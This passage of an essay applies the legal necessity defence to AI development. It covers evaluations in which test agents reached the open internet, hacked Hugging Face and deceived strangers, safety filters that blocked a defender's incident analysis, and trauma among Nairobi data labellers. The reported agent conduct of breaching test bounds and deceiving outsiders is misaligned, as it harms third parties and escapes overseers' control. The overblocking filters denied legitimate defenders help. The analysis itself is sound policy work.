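No court has yet tested these allegations. In the reply quoted in CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, OpenAI said that the suit seemed to single it out over a challenge that every major AI laboratory had identified. It did not say that the harm had been necessary. The complaint about being singled out may be fair, but it does not help OpenAI with the own-fault limit, because the more widely companies knew of the problem, the easier it was to foresee.

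Anthropic's fault was different. It thought the tests were sealed off from the internet, but they were not, because of a misunderstanding with the outside firm that ran them. Better checks would have caught this. Anthropic has since conceded that it was "largely relying on a single layer of defense".

Anthropic now asks its testing partners to adopt safer test designs, which rely on ordinary precautions. By default the test has no internet access, and somebody verifies this before it begins. The instructions state which targets are off limits, the testers make sure that the task can be solved, and a monitor stops any run that goes out of bounds. The UK institute already had finer network controls in its other evaluations. These measures are the legal alternative that defeats a necessity plea, and they seem cheap compared with the cost of developing the models.

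One reply is that safer designs look obvious only in hindsight. The institute says that the risk of open internet access had seemed acceptable with earlier models, and a court should judge people by what they could have known. But the institute also admits that it was too slow to revisit that judgment as models improved, and after the summer of 2026 no tester can claim to be surprised. One test had six bad runs in 141,006, or about one in 23,500, and the other had ten in 122, or about one in twelve. The tests differed too much for a comparison of these rates to mean much, but anyone who repeats either test unchanged can expect more victims, just as a system with a known error rate can be expected to produce more wrongful arrests.

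The other reply is that a sealed test is less realistic and may miss what a model would do in the real world. This is a good reason to test some models with more freedom, but it does little to excuse these breaches. Anthropic meant to seal its tests, so it cannot have needed the internet connection for realism. The UK institute let its agents go online to download tools, but they didn't need to be able to message strangers to do that.

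Suppose that an open test prevents $100 million of expected damage after a model's release, and that a sealed test prevents $95 million. If the open test does $10 million of expected damage to outsiders, a developer could mistakenly justify it by comparing it with no test at all. The defence requires the harm to be necessary, so the relevant comparison is with the sealed test. On that comparison, the open test causes $10 million of damage to prevent an extra $5 million.

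### The case for testing

Developers still have a strong argument for testing. Anthropic says that companies test models before release because they don't yet know what the models can do. An agent that will deceive a stranger to finish an exercise might also deceive people while working for a million customers, with no institute watching its transcripts. A developer forced to choose between a test that risked a few hundred rows of somebody's data and an untested release should run the test.

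This argument more than meets the proportionality requirement. It also meets the causal link requirement much better than Kaufmyn's blockade or the claim that income from a harmful product pays for safety. Testers learn something about the model itself, and the developer can act on it without persuading anybody else. Anthropic says that the safeguards on its publicly available models would have blocked the behaviour in its three incidents, and it uses tests to help decide which safeguards to build. A reasonable person could easily believe that such tests prevent harm.

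Imminence is more doubtful. The danger may be close if the release is a month away, but the company sets the release date. It can also lawfully avoid the danger by keeping an untested model off the market until it has a safe test. OpenAI might reply that delay also causes harm. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, have argued that the future will be safer if many people have access to powerful AI and can build defences against it. They compared this to making cars safe through better roads and seat-belt laws. But car makers crash-test their prototypes on private tracks. If broad access makes people safer, that is a reason to release a model after testing it properly.

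OpenAI also called the attack on Hugging Face a "warning shot" for the world. Other companies learned from it, and Anthropic might not have found its own breaches otherwise. That benefit cannot support a plea of necessity, because nobody ran the test to produce it and Hugging Face never agreed to be attacked for that purpose.

In California's nuisance case against OpenAI, a court may face a question much like choice of evils even if OpenAI never mentions necessity. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026), the state contends that the damage unsafe testing could do to companies, public bodies and ordinary people online outweighs its value to society. Because the claim concerns unsafe testing, OpenAI could prove that testing is enormously valuable and still lose if safer testing would have achieved nearly as much. In an earlier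 suit over the same attack, filed in September, a public interest law group asks a court to stop OpenAI's agents from hacking anyone again. *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI calls that suit without merit.

### When a government runs the test

The UK institute did not build the models it tested and earns nothing from their release, so it has a better claim than a company to be acting for the people it is trying to protect. Holding a model back is an obvious alternative to a risky test for a company, but not for the institute, which has no power to keep a model off the market. If the institute stopped testing, the public would have to rely more on what developers say about their own products.

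Its position on the design of the test is worse than Anthropic's, though. Its agents' behaviour surprised it, but it knew that they had internet access, and it had not told them what they must not do there.

A public body may also need statutory authority in advance, as Barak held that Israel's interrogators did. British police and intelligence agencies can apply for a warrant to interfere with people's computers, but an institute that evaluates AI models cannot. Parliament could authorise tests on the open internet, with limits on their targets and compensation for anyone they harm. If the tests are as valuable as the institute believes, it should be able to persuade Parliament to authorise them. A company could lobby for such a law, but it cannot claim to represent the public in the meantime.

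### The Nairobi labellers

AI safety measures caused a milder harm while Hugging Face was investigating the attack. Its staff tried to analyse the intruder's commands with commercial AI models, but the models' safety filters blocked the requests because they could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. The staff instead used a model that ran on Hugging Face's own machines. Companies that install such filters know they will sometimes block legitimate requests. But refusing a service is rarely unlawful, so companies would rarely need a defence for it, and Hugging Face said the episode was not an argument against the filters.

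Building a filter can do more serious harm. Billy Perrigo's January 2023 *Time* article, *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour*, describes people in Nairobi who had labelled text for OpenAI. The company needed labelled examples to train a filter that would stop its chatbot from producing descriptions of child abuse, torture and murder. From November 2021 it sent tens of thousands of passages to Sama, an outsourcing firm with offices in Kenya, where about three dozen people sorted them.

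The workers told Perrigo they read between 150 and 250 passages in a nine-hour shift, though Sama said it was 70. OpenAI paid Sama $12.50 an hour for the work. Perrigo reported that the workers took home between $1.32 and $2 of that, while Sama put it at between $1.46 and $3.74. Four workers said the work had scarred them mentally, and one described recurring visions of a passage about sexual abuse. Sama ended the contracts in February 2022, eight months early.

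OpenAI told *Time* that classifying harmful material was "a necessary step" in keeping it out of training data and building tools to detect it. OpenAI was using "necessary" in its everyday sense, not as a legal defence, and had not been charged with any offence.

In January 2023 Sama announced that it would stop all work on sensitive content. That May more than 150 people who had moderated or labelled material for Facebook, TikTok and ChatGPT voted in Nairobi to form a union. In July four of the ChatGPT labellers petitioned the Kenyan parliament to investigate, saying that their contracts had not properly described the work. In April 2025 unions from several countries launched an alliance of content moderators in Nairobi to press for limits on exposure and better mental health care.

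No court appears to have decided a claim by the ChatGPT labellers, but people who did similar work have brought claims. Sama also employed people in Nairobi to remove violent posts from Facebook. In September 2024 Kenya's Court of Appeal held that Kenyan courts could hear their claims against Facebook's owner, Meta, which had objected that it was a foreign company. That December, lawyers filed a Nairobi psychiatrist's reports diagnosing more than 140 of the moderators with post-traumatic stress disorder. In the United States, six people who had done similar work for Scale AI, which supplies training data to AI developers, sued the company in January 2025 over psychological harm they said the work had caused.

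### Contract, pay and gentler methods

OpenAI and Sama chose to give workers this text knowing what kind of text it was, so the labelling fits the form of the necessity defence much better than the breaches do. They could argue that a few dozen people read it so that millions of users, some of them children, would not have to. The causal link between the labelling and the protection of users was also short, because the filter worked directly on the chatbot.

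An employer needs the defence only if its workers have not consented to the harm. Police officers who examine images of child abuse accept the same kind of harm, and their employers are not expected to plead necessity. A labeller can also consent by contract if she knows what she will be reading, can refuse particular material, and can leave without losing everything. The petitioners say that the Nairobi labellers signed their contracts without knowing what they would be reading. If the petitioners are right, the firms would have to justify the harm some other way. Necessity would require them to show that they had no reasonable alternative, but they could have described the job honestly.

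Poverty complicates a worker's consent to a job but does not always invalidate it. According to Perrigo, when Sama ended the contracts, some labellers moved to lower-paid work and others lost their jobs. Losing a bad job does not help someone who took it because the alternatives were worse. But a worker's lack of alternatives does not excuse an employer from improving the job.

Higher pay would make the bargain fairer, but it would not prevent the visions. It matters to the necessity defence mainly because it shows how much the firms could have afforded. If 36 people worked nine hours a day, five days a week, for thirteen weeks, an extra $10 an hour each would have cost about $210,000, which could instead have paid for shorter shifts. When Perrigo's article appeared, investors were discussing a deal that would value OpenAI at $29 billion. The duty to compensate, which *Vincent* imposed on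 a shipowner who had done nothing wrong, would also cover treatment for those who fell ill.

Methods that reduce workers' exposure to harmful content have since improved. In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Yuntao Bai and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to avoid harmful answers by having an AI judge them against written principles, so that people did not have to label the harmful ones. In August 2023 OpenAI said GPT-4 could apply a content policy to posts and relieve human moderators of much of the mental burden. It would be unfair to blame OpenAI for not using these methods in 2021, when neither was an option for Sama's workers. But shorter shifts, lower quotas and easy access to counselling were available then. The workers said they seldom got counselling because of the pressure to be productive, though Sama disputed this.

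A developer that still has people read such text in nine-hour shifts today would find it very hard to call the harm necessary. But people are still needed to check the AI's mistakes and recognise kinds of abuse it has never seen, and a model that labels abusive text well probably learned to do so partly from people's earlier labels. Coleridge's question about why Parker was chosen also applies to the people who do this remaining work. Developers can spread the reading more widely, including among their own staff in San Francisco, so that nobody reads very much of it.

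The danger of extinction adds little to the developer's case. The Nairobi filter made a chatbot fit for public use, which was worth doing, but it did not noticeably lower the chance that AI would kill everyone. A filter that stopped a model from explaining how to make a biological weapon would much more plausibly lower that chance. Its labellers would mostly read about laboratory methods, which is unlikely to traumatise them.
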